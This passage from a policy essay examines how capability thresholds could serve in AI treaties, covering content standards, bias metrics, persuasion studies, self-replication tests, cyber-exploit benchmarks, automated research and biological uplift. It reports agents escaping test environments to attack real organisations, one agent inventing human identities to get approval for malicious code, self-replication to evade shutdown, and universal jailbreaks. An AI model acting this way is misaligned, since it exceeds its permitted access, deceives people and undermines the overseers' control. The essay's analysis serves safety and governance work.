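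Trump's order told OMB to "avoid over-prescription", so the lack of numbers may have been deliberate and does not prove that setting them was impossible. The American experience is more discouraging about agreement on definitions, because within a year OMB, the Department of Energy and the GSA, which all answer to the same president, described the same duty in three different ways.

### China's pass rates

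China's Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, and a national standard sets out detailed requirements, including numerical criteria for content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the standard as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements. The version in force is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

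The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of these.

An appendix offered "for reference" describes how to check this. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank has at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software that looks for keywords or classifies text also checks answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check.

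A model could score well on this test by refusing every sensitive question, so the appendix adds a second test. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics.

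| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules apply | Federal purchases | Services offered to the public |
| Question set | No common set; prompt pairs suggested | At least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks |
| Key | Truthful, objective, free of "ideological dogmas" | None of the 31 risks present |
| Scorer | Vendors, with government tests in some contracts | People and software |
| Pass mark | None | 90% acceptable outputs; refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% |

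The 90% rule works fairly well as a measurement. A model whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time over the long run has only about a 3% chance of passing a 1,000-question check. The weaknesses are mostly in the question bank. Because the score pools all the risks, a model could fail every question about discrimination by gender, age and ethnicity and still pass, since those three subjects, with 50 questions each, make up only 7.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A company that builds its own bank can also write easy questions. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are in such a competitive industry.

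All of these weaknesses can be fixed. Negotiators could require a separate pass mark for each risk and have a joint laboratory write the questions, but they would find it much harder to agree on which answers should pass. Suppose the United States and China adopted the Chinese method with a shared set of questions, and one question asked what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. An American scorer would accept an answer describing how the army killed protesters. A Chinese scorer could mark the same answer as "harming the national image", which is one of the listed risks. More questions and larger samples would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

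The standard's accuracy requirement has a similar problem. Providers must bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but mainstream perception differs between China and the United States much more than scientific knowledge does.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

For classifiers, systems that sort cases into categories such as "fraudulent" and "honest", disagreement about bias can follow from arithmetic alone. Four quantities describe how a classifier performs on a group of people:

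- The base rate, p, is the share of cases that really are fraudulent.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of fraudulent cases that the classifier misses.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags.

Any three of them fix the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

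Suppose a government uses a model to flag fraudulent visa applications from two countries, with 1,000 applicants from each. The base rate of fraud is 0.5 among applicants from the first country and 0.2 among those from the second. The model's positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.8 for both countries, so its flags are equally reliable. Its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.2 for both, so it misses the same share of fraud.

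The first country has 500 fraudulent applicants, of whom the model catches 400. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it flagged 500 people in total, including 100 of the 500 honest applicants, for a false-positive rate of 0.20. The second country has 200 fraudulent applicants. The model catches 160 of them and flags 200 people in total, including 40 of the 800 honest applicants, for a false-positive rate of 0.05. An honest applicant from the first country is therefore four times as likely to be flagged.

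The first country's government would call the model biased, the government using it would reply that the model applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, and both descriptions would be accurate.

A better model could reduce the first country's false-positive rate to 0.05 while still catching 400 fraudulent applicants. It would then flag only 25 honest people, so about 6% of its flags would be mistaken. In the second country, 20% would still be mistaken, so that country could now complain. A useful classifier can perform equally in both countries on all three measures only if the base rates are equal or it never raises a false alarm.

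A treaty that requires only that AI systems be "unbiased" would let each state choose a measure that its own systems pass. One state could certify a visa-screening model because its flags are equally reliable for each nationality, and another could reject it because its false-positive rates differ, without either misreporting anything. Drafters can prevent this by naming the measure, but they would then be choosing which group bears more of the errors. They would also need to agree on the base rates, which come from past investigations that may have concentrated on one country's citizens.

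The formula does not directly apply to an essay or a political conversation, because neither has a correct label to compare against. But a chatbot acts as a classifier when an employer uses it to sort job applications, and also when it decides whether to refuse a question. China's two refusal rates are in effect limits on false negatives and false positives. Suppose a model just meets both limits and ought to refuse one in every 100 questions its users ask. Out of 10,000 questions, it would rightly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 495, so 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. The official method would not reveal this problem, because it tests the two kinds of question separately.

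### The case for content criteria

Content criteria address harms that models already in use can cause. A hiring model that rejects qualified women does damage even if it could never find a software flaw or help anyone build a weapon. Content also reaches many people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI for text conversations with the public.

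Governments already share some law on discrimination. The United States and China are both parties to the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions that have a discriminatory "purpose or effect". Testing a model's outputs can measure the effect. A numerical threshold is also possible. In 1978, for example, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that made a hiring procedure suspect if one group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

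The current American and Chinese texts overlap on discrimination. Trump's order condemns discrimination by race or sex, and the Chinese standard lists discrimination by ethnicity and gender among its risks. If a tester submits two job applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, both governments' rules imply that the model should rate them equally. A treaty confined to cases like this could use the same scoring standard for both countries. But a biased hiring model mostly harms people in the country that uses it, and that country can act without a treaty. The case for a treaty is stronger for exported models, because a state may want assurance about a system that someone else trained.

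State propaganda crosses borders by design, and governments have tried to restrict false statements by treaty before. Parties to a 1936 League of Nations convention agreed to stop radio broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcasters knew, or should have known, were false. Nazi Germany never joined. A similar AI treaty would have the same difficulty, because a government would have less reason to join the more it had to give up. A government that did join could also dispute each verdict, because the answer key used to judge truthfulness would concern its own conduct.

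Rival governments agree about many narrow factual matters, such as the safe dose of a common medicine or what to do after a radiation leak. Negotiators could build a question bank from these. Each government would submit questions with answers, and negotiators would keep only the questions on which the governments' answers matched. Checking would be fairly easy, since anyone can question a released model, although a model that detected the test might answer more carefully than usual.

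A test limited to questions whose answers all the governments accept is probably the most workable kind of content criterion. It could identify models that give dangerous medical or emergency advice. But it would exclude most of the questions that could expose propaganda, because governments disagree on them, so a model could get a perfect score and still repeat its government's account of a war.

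### Persuasion as a capability

Persuasion is a capability, even though a model exercises it through what it writes. Testers can measure how much a model changes people's opinions without deciding which opinions are correct.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. An AI system or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, without the participants being told which it was. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

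The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they faced. They beat random online workers by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

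The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how each of their earlier conversations had gone, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They became 1.0 point more persuasive, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Restricting the AI had a much larger effect. When it had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before replying, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

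In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. Talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects were large, but most of them did not last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

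A treaty would therefore have to specify when to measure the effect. With a threshold of five points, these systems would exceed the limit on the day of the conversation but fall well below it several months later. The later figure seems the better guide to lasting political influence, but a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

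Human performance is a natural threshold, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Participants in the Athens Roundtable discussed keeping "superhuman persuasion" off the market. If that means beating experts in text conversations, the tested systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already qualify. A stricter definition might exclude them. The test participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

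A truthfulness rule would not solve the problem. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their sense that the other party had lied. This evidence is partly correlational, and Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say exactly why more claims persuade more people. But it suggests that a model could persuade very effectively by choosing among true statements, and such a model would pass any test of truthfulness.

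Testing persuasion also takes thousands of people, and the results depend on where the test is run. A Chinese laboratory would need Chinese participants and issues that matter to them, so it could honestly report a different figure from a British laboratory for the same model. This is less of a problem when testing whether a model can break into a computer, because both laboratories can use identical computers.

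Even if negotiators agreed on a numerical limit on persuasive ability, it would cover a charity's fundraising and a health ministry's vaccination campaign as well as a foreign influence operation. To restrict only the influence operation, they would have to agree on which messages count as interference.

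## Autonomous replication and exploit discovery as treaty criteria

Testers can measure autonomous replication and exploit discovery with computers alone, whereas they need thousands of volunteers to measure persuasion. In autonomous replication, a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The IDAIS scientists proposed red lines for self-copying and for cyberattacks, both of which could do harm across borders. A copy can run in any country, and an attack on a popular program works wherever people use that program.

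### How testers count successes

A tester connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands on a computer and read the output before choosing the next command. The tester then puts this agent in a closed environment, such as a few computers with no outside connection, and gives it a task whose outcome a program can check. In a cyber test, the agent usually has to find a "flag", a short piece of text stored where only a successful intruder could read it. In a replication test, it may have to start a working copy of a model on another machine. The tester sets a fixed limit on the agent's processing, repeats the task several times, and scores the agent by the share of runs that succeed.

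Rival governments would find it hard to dispute the scoring, because each would check the agent's output against the same hidden text. But their laboratories could still report different scores for the same model, because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompting and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold also needed only about 13% as much processing to reach a 25% success rate.

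With a treaty threshold of 50%, two laboratories could therefore run the test honestly and measure 45% and 54%. Negotiators could prescribe a single scaffold, which would make the results comparable but understate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Or they could let each laboratory build the best scaffold it can and accept that the score partly measures the laboratory's skill. AISI generally runs each task ten times per model, which also leaves a wide margin of error.

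### The parts of replication

To replicate across the internet, a model has to obtain a copy of its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), obtain computing power, start the copy on it, and keep the copy running. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for replication, has 20 evaluations that test such abilities separately. In one task, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

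AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. These figures predate the models of 2026, which probably do better.

These tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings. AISI warned that success on RepliBench does not guarantee success in the real world, and thought 2025 models were unlikely to replicate there because they would have had to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to run the copy and keep access to the machine. The rise from 5% to 60% was in capability, not in the tendency to replicate, since AISI had no evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously.

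Scoring each step separately can make the whole task look easier than it is. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps. With one attempt per step, it completes all four in 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of runs. With up to three attempts per step, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, and it completes all four in about 77% of runs. A failed attempt has no consequences in a laboratory, but in the real world it may alert a bank or a cloud provider, so assuming a single attempt could be more realistic for some steps and assuming three for others.

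### The claim that models had already crossed the line

The first prominent claim of successful replication came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models with publicly downloadable weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They told each model to start a copy of itself on the device it was using, and then did not intervene. A run succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 runs and Alibaba's in 9 of 10.

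The choice of models made sense because a copy of a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 would still depend on the company's servers, so OpenAI could switch off the original and the copy together. But the set-up made the task easier. The system started in a folder that held its own weights and program files, on a machine with enough chips to run two copies. It didn't have to find its weights, pay for computing power or get past any security. The remaining work was mainly copying files, starting programs and fixing errors, which a human administrator would consider routine.

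In the paper's most alarming scenario, a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown. Here too the experimenters had helped, by adding code that detected the shutdown and ordered the system to replicate first. The experiment gives no evidence that the system would have resisted a shutdown without that instruction.

In the researchers' defence, they had first run the experiment on two computers connected by a local network, and a copy had worked on the second. The systems also dealt with problems that nobody had prepared them for, sometimes over more than 30 steps. But in one failed run, the system responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the server running its own model.

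Pan and colleagues showed that mid-sized models of 2024 could perform one part of replication when someone supplied the other parts. This mattered because OpenAI and Google had just reported very low replication risks for their own models, but it was much less than the paper's title claimed. A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory had found that neither of the two models in the original study could. An agreed definition of replication would at least have allowed the two Chinese laboratories to establish whether they were measuring the same thing.

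### Components or the whole chain

Two experiments in 2026 came closer to testing the whole chain. In May, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, put agents in a small network and told them to break into another computer and start a copy there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. A successful copy could also attack the next machine.

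Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of those two models, so the agents installed copies of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. A strict definition of "self-replication" would exclude this, but a treaty should probably cover it, since an agent that spreads a capable model from machine to machine is dangerous whichever model it spreads. When Qwen models copied themselves, one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts, while an older one with 122 billion succeeded in 6% to 19%. A size threshold set between the two would have covered only the model that was worse at replicating.

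Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he objected that the testers had planted the flaws the agents exploited, and that a company with even moderate monitoring would notice someone moving 100 gigabytes through its network for each new copy.

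The second experiment bears on the objection about size because it used small models and cheap devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

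According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, "simplified" meant that the testers had removed some of the security steps. Outside experts disagreed about how much the results mattered. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the paper interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider and said its likelihood was unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

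| Test | What the testers supplied | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2023–2025 | Simplified tasks, tested separately | Completing a task | From under 5% to over 60% |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | The model's files and a machine to run the copy | A separate working copy | 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | A network with planted flaws | A copy on a machine the agent had broken into | 6% to 81%, depending on the model |
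| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | A network with some security steps removed | The whole sequence | GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded |

A treaty that used only the phrase "can replicate" could therefore refer to any of these results. If it meant any one component, it would cover many ordinary products, since businesses pay agents to rent servers and install software on them. If it meant the whole chain under realistic conditions, few legitimate products would qualify, and governments would find the capability easier to restrict. But the threshold might then give very little warning. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double its numbers within days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy becomes about a thousand in a month.

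Negotiators could attach different duties to the two definitions. High scores on the components could trigger notification and more frequent tests, and success in the whole chain could trigger restrictions on release. The treaty would also have to state what testers supply to the model. A usable clause might require that the model start with no money and no access to its own weights, on a network with a specified level of security, and count a copy only if it is still running after a week. The Fudan experiment would have come out differently under any of these conditions.

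### Finding and exploiting software flaws

AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed less than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By the end of 2025, the best models completed half of them, and one had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

The institute also measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. Length has the advantage that it doesn't run out at 100%, as a percentage score does. It grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

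H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated d at eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

The doubling time determines how quickly a fixed treaty threshold becomes outdated. The Council of Europe's Convention opened for signature a little over two years ago and still needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Over two years, the length of task that models can complete grows 8-fold if it doubles every eight months, and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A one-hour threshold would have seemed remote in early 2023, but models had passed it by mid-2025. A treaty with a fixed threshold could therefore come into force when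 every new model already exceeded it.

Unlike a single task, however long, an attack requires many successes in a row. To test for this, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate a target. In a range with nine flags, 2025 models were increasingly able to find the easiest of the first three flags but seldom found the other two. By 2026, models were finishing a much longer exercise, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, a later version of it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

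The success rate for a 32-step attack can change very quickly. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.3. A model that finished 60% would need about 98.4%, so improving by about two percentage points per step would double the success rate for the whole attack. Inspectors who watched only that rate could see almost no change for a year and then a sudden jump, so a treaty would do better to have them also record how far each run got.

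A threshold of half the runs would cover the later version of Mythos Preview but not the earlier one, although they share a name. An agreement would need to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Otherwise, a developer could have an early version tested and then deploy a stronger one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Companies adopted cyber thresholds before governments did. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes their policies as "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, the company will delay the model unless certain protections are in place. Two of his six suggested tripwires concern cyberattacks. One is the ability to greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and the other is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable,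 previously unknown flaws.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can build working attacks, without human help, on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

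OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

Both definitions describe what a model could do in the world, and no test score corresponds exactly to "many" or "well-protected". Karnofsky noticed this problem in the first company policies, whose broad descriptions left testers much room for interpretation. The tests were also far easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. That was acceptable while models failed them, since a model that cannot do an easy task cannot do a hard one. But passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

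His remedy is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes it, evaluators should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, because they have no better way to rule it out. This is useful for a treaty because governments would have to agree only on the hardest test and on what to do when a model passes it, not on whether the model is dangerous.

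### The dual-use objection

Attackers and the engineers who repair flaws use the same skill to find them, which is why AISI calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use." If a treaty prohibited models above a certain score, hospitals and power companies would lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while criminals with illegal copies and states outside the treaty would keep theirs. No test could separate the harmful ability from the useful one, because engineers often have to show that an attack works before anyone will pay for the repair.

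This is a good argument against banning the capability, but most duties in an agreement need not be bans. They can govern who has access to a model instead of whether it exists. OpenAI's release of Astra follows this pattern. A treaty could require the same of every developer, with restrictions that begin when a model reaches a given score and exempt a list of approved users. Software companies could use a new model to fix their products for some months before the public gets it. AISI calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious actors can use it.

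The buffer depends on the restrictions holding. In every system it had tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that defeats a model's refusals across many harmful subjects. Companies have made these harder to find. AISI's experts took ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Protection in other areas has improved less.

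Restrictions on access to a model stop working once its weights are published. Anyone can then cheaply remove the model's refusal training, and the developer cannot take the weights back. According to external data that AISI cites, the best open models were between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. An agreement that restricted access to closed models but allowed the release of equally capable open ones would therefore delay wide access to each generation by less than a year. That may be enough time to repair the most important software, but a treaty would have to cover the release of weights to restrict access for longer.

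The reply also works better against criminals than between governments. Suppose the United States certified that only 50 approved organisations could use a model's full cyber capabilities. A Chinese official would want to know whether the National Security Agency was one of them. Controlling access protects both countries from hackers but does little to reduce their fear of each other. Limiting which models may exist would address that fear, but it would also take the model away from the people repairing software.

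### Would a threshold have caught the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit discovery, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face, which they had concluded might hold solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI said the agents were extremely focused on solving the task.

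A modest capability threshold, such as completing the 32-step simulation in two of ten runs, would have covered OpenAI's models before the breach. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had already completed it in three of ten. A threshold at OpenAI's Critical level would have been too late, because the company first assigned that level to a model in September.

An early trigger would have helped only if it had required OpenAI to contain dangerous models securely while testing them, which might have prevented the breach. Notification would have told other governments that OpenAI had a powerful model, but it would not have stopped the test. A restriction on release would have had no effect because OpenAI had not released the model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level.

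The case shows a circularity in capability thresholds. An agreement's security duties apply only once a test shows that a model is dangerous enough, but in this case the test itself was the dangerous event. Negotiators could avoid this by treating a model as over the threshold if the developer's previous model passed it, so that the security duties would apply from the new model's first test.

The breach was one of several such incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that its testers ran 122 times across several models in July. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented human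 identities while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website.

The two rates, about one run in 47,000 and one in 12, are not comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, while Anthropic attributed its incidents to mistakes in setting up the environments. But AISI's result shows why a score for exploit discovery is an incomplete warning. Such a score measures whether an agent can attack a system when told to, but in these runs agents acted against targets that nobody had given them. Testers would have to count such actions separately, as a measure of propensity.

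AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. A treaty that relied on AISI as its laboratory would have had no new results from the riskiest tests for about two months. The tighter control of internet access may also make the tests less informative, because AISI had provided that access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have. A joint laboratory would need its own containment rules before it tested its first model, and a second laboratory to take over if it had to stop.

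### Automated AI research as a further candidate

Karnofsky's six tripwires omit replication but include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. A model with that ability might not be able to attack anything itself, but it could help a company produce more capable models so quickly that a treaty's tests and duties fell behind.

Concern about this is widespread in the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the statement does not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought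 having a plan was better than panicking.

Some researchers have tried to define when research counts as automated. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering if the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a stricter "Automated Coder" milestone, which is reached when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than do without AI.

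These definitions are clear, but nobody can observe whether they are met, because the test would require a company to dismiss half its engineers, and none will do that. Clymer and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as how much code the agents write, whether they can complete tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful the technical staff find them. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The paper's contributors include researchers from Fudan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and American and Canadian institutions, so the concept at least has supporters in both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

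Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is crossed if AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities rapidly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They think this threshold may never be crossed. A test for it would have to predict a year of research, which is harder than checking whether an agent has found a flag.

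Anthropic uses the pace of progress. Its test is whether AI has produced a sustained twofold speed-up, so that two years of progress would take one. This is closer to what people fear than a count of lines of code, and it allows for the fact that faster coding may not make research much faster. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by

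1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8, which is below the threshold. If coding became instantaneous, the speed-up would be exactly 2, and all the remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments to finish.

For a treaty, the twofold test has two drawbacks. Because the faster pace must be sustained, someone has to observe it for a while before declaring it, and by then the company may have advanced well beyond what its last inspection found. The test also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which is hard to make if the company also hired more people and bought more chips in the same period. Running the model in a closed environment cannot provide that estimate, so an outside laboratory would need the company's internal records, many of which the company would regard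 as trade secrets.

Proposals in the United States differ on what should follow once AI research is automated. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that, if pacing becomes necessary, the government specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so most of their advice concerns preparation, including better information about companies' progress.

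The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill, already contains a trigger of this kind. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" makes this partly a test of propensity. Read literally, it would exempt a model that could do all of a company's research but only did so when asked. The word "materially" leaves open whether the acceleration has to be 5% or 500%.

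In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the group is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It sets out four options:

- The government could temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models at all.
- It could make them spend most of their compute on other things, for example 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
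- It could let them use only older models for AI research, such as ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors estimate whether a company exceeds it.

The group considers the risk limit the best option if governments can implement it well, but also the easiest to abuse, because it depends on the assessors' judgement. The nine-month rule avoids much of the difficulty of measuring capability, because an inspector would check when a model finished training, which the model cannot change by underperforming in a test. The inspector would still have to decide which uses count as AI research, and a nine-month-old model could be very capable if progress had been fast. But the rule would slow a company most when its models were improving fastest, and those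 who doubt that AI will speed up research could accept it because they would expect to lose little by it.

AI Futures would use broadly the same options internationally and expects them to achieve more there. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, whereas an agreement between them could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time. The agreement could also leave large amounts of compute unused for AI development. If it collapsed, both countries could immediately use that compute to advance very quickly, so as a successful slowdown went on, each government would have more reason to worry about the other leaving.

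## Biological uplift as a treaty criterion

The twofold test for automated research requires an estimate of how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Measuring biological uplift also requires comparing results with and without AI, but testers can observe both cases. They give a model to some participants and not to others, then compare how far each group gets on tasks relevant to making a biological weapon.

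If p₁ is the share of people who succeed without the model and p₂ the share who succeed with it, testers can report uplift as a difference, p₂ − p₁, or as a ratio, p₂/p₁. A treaty would have to specify which. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but among 1,000 people the first means three more successes and the second means 600 more.

Uplift can change while the model stays the same because, unlike a score for replication or exploit discovery, it depends partly on people and the other resources available to them. If search engines improve, for example, the baseline p₁ rises and the model's uplift shrinks, even though the model can still do everything it could before.

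### Choices that change the answer

Two laboratories could honestly report different uplift for the same model because they recruited different people. A trained biologist can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, but also needs less help. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reports full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for people with little skill.

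Companies have also disagreed about what the control group may use. In the May 2025 policies that the brief compares, Anthropic measured against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI against the tools of 2021, while Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. Suppose 4% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 8% with today's tools, and 12% with today's tools plus a new model. The success rate with the new model would be triple the rate with 2021 tools, but only one and a half times the rate with today's tools.

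Updating the baseline as new models are released can hide a growing danger. If each model raises success by 20% over the one before, four releases double it, but no single release comes close to doing so. And if the control group may use any model already on the market, a new model that only equals those has no measured uplift. Fixing the baseline to the tools available in a given year avoids both problems, but testers then have to keep the control group from using anything newer, which becomes less realistic every year.

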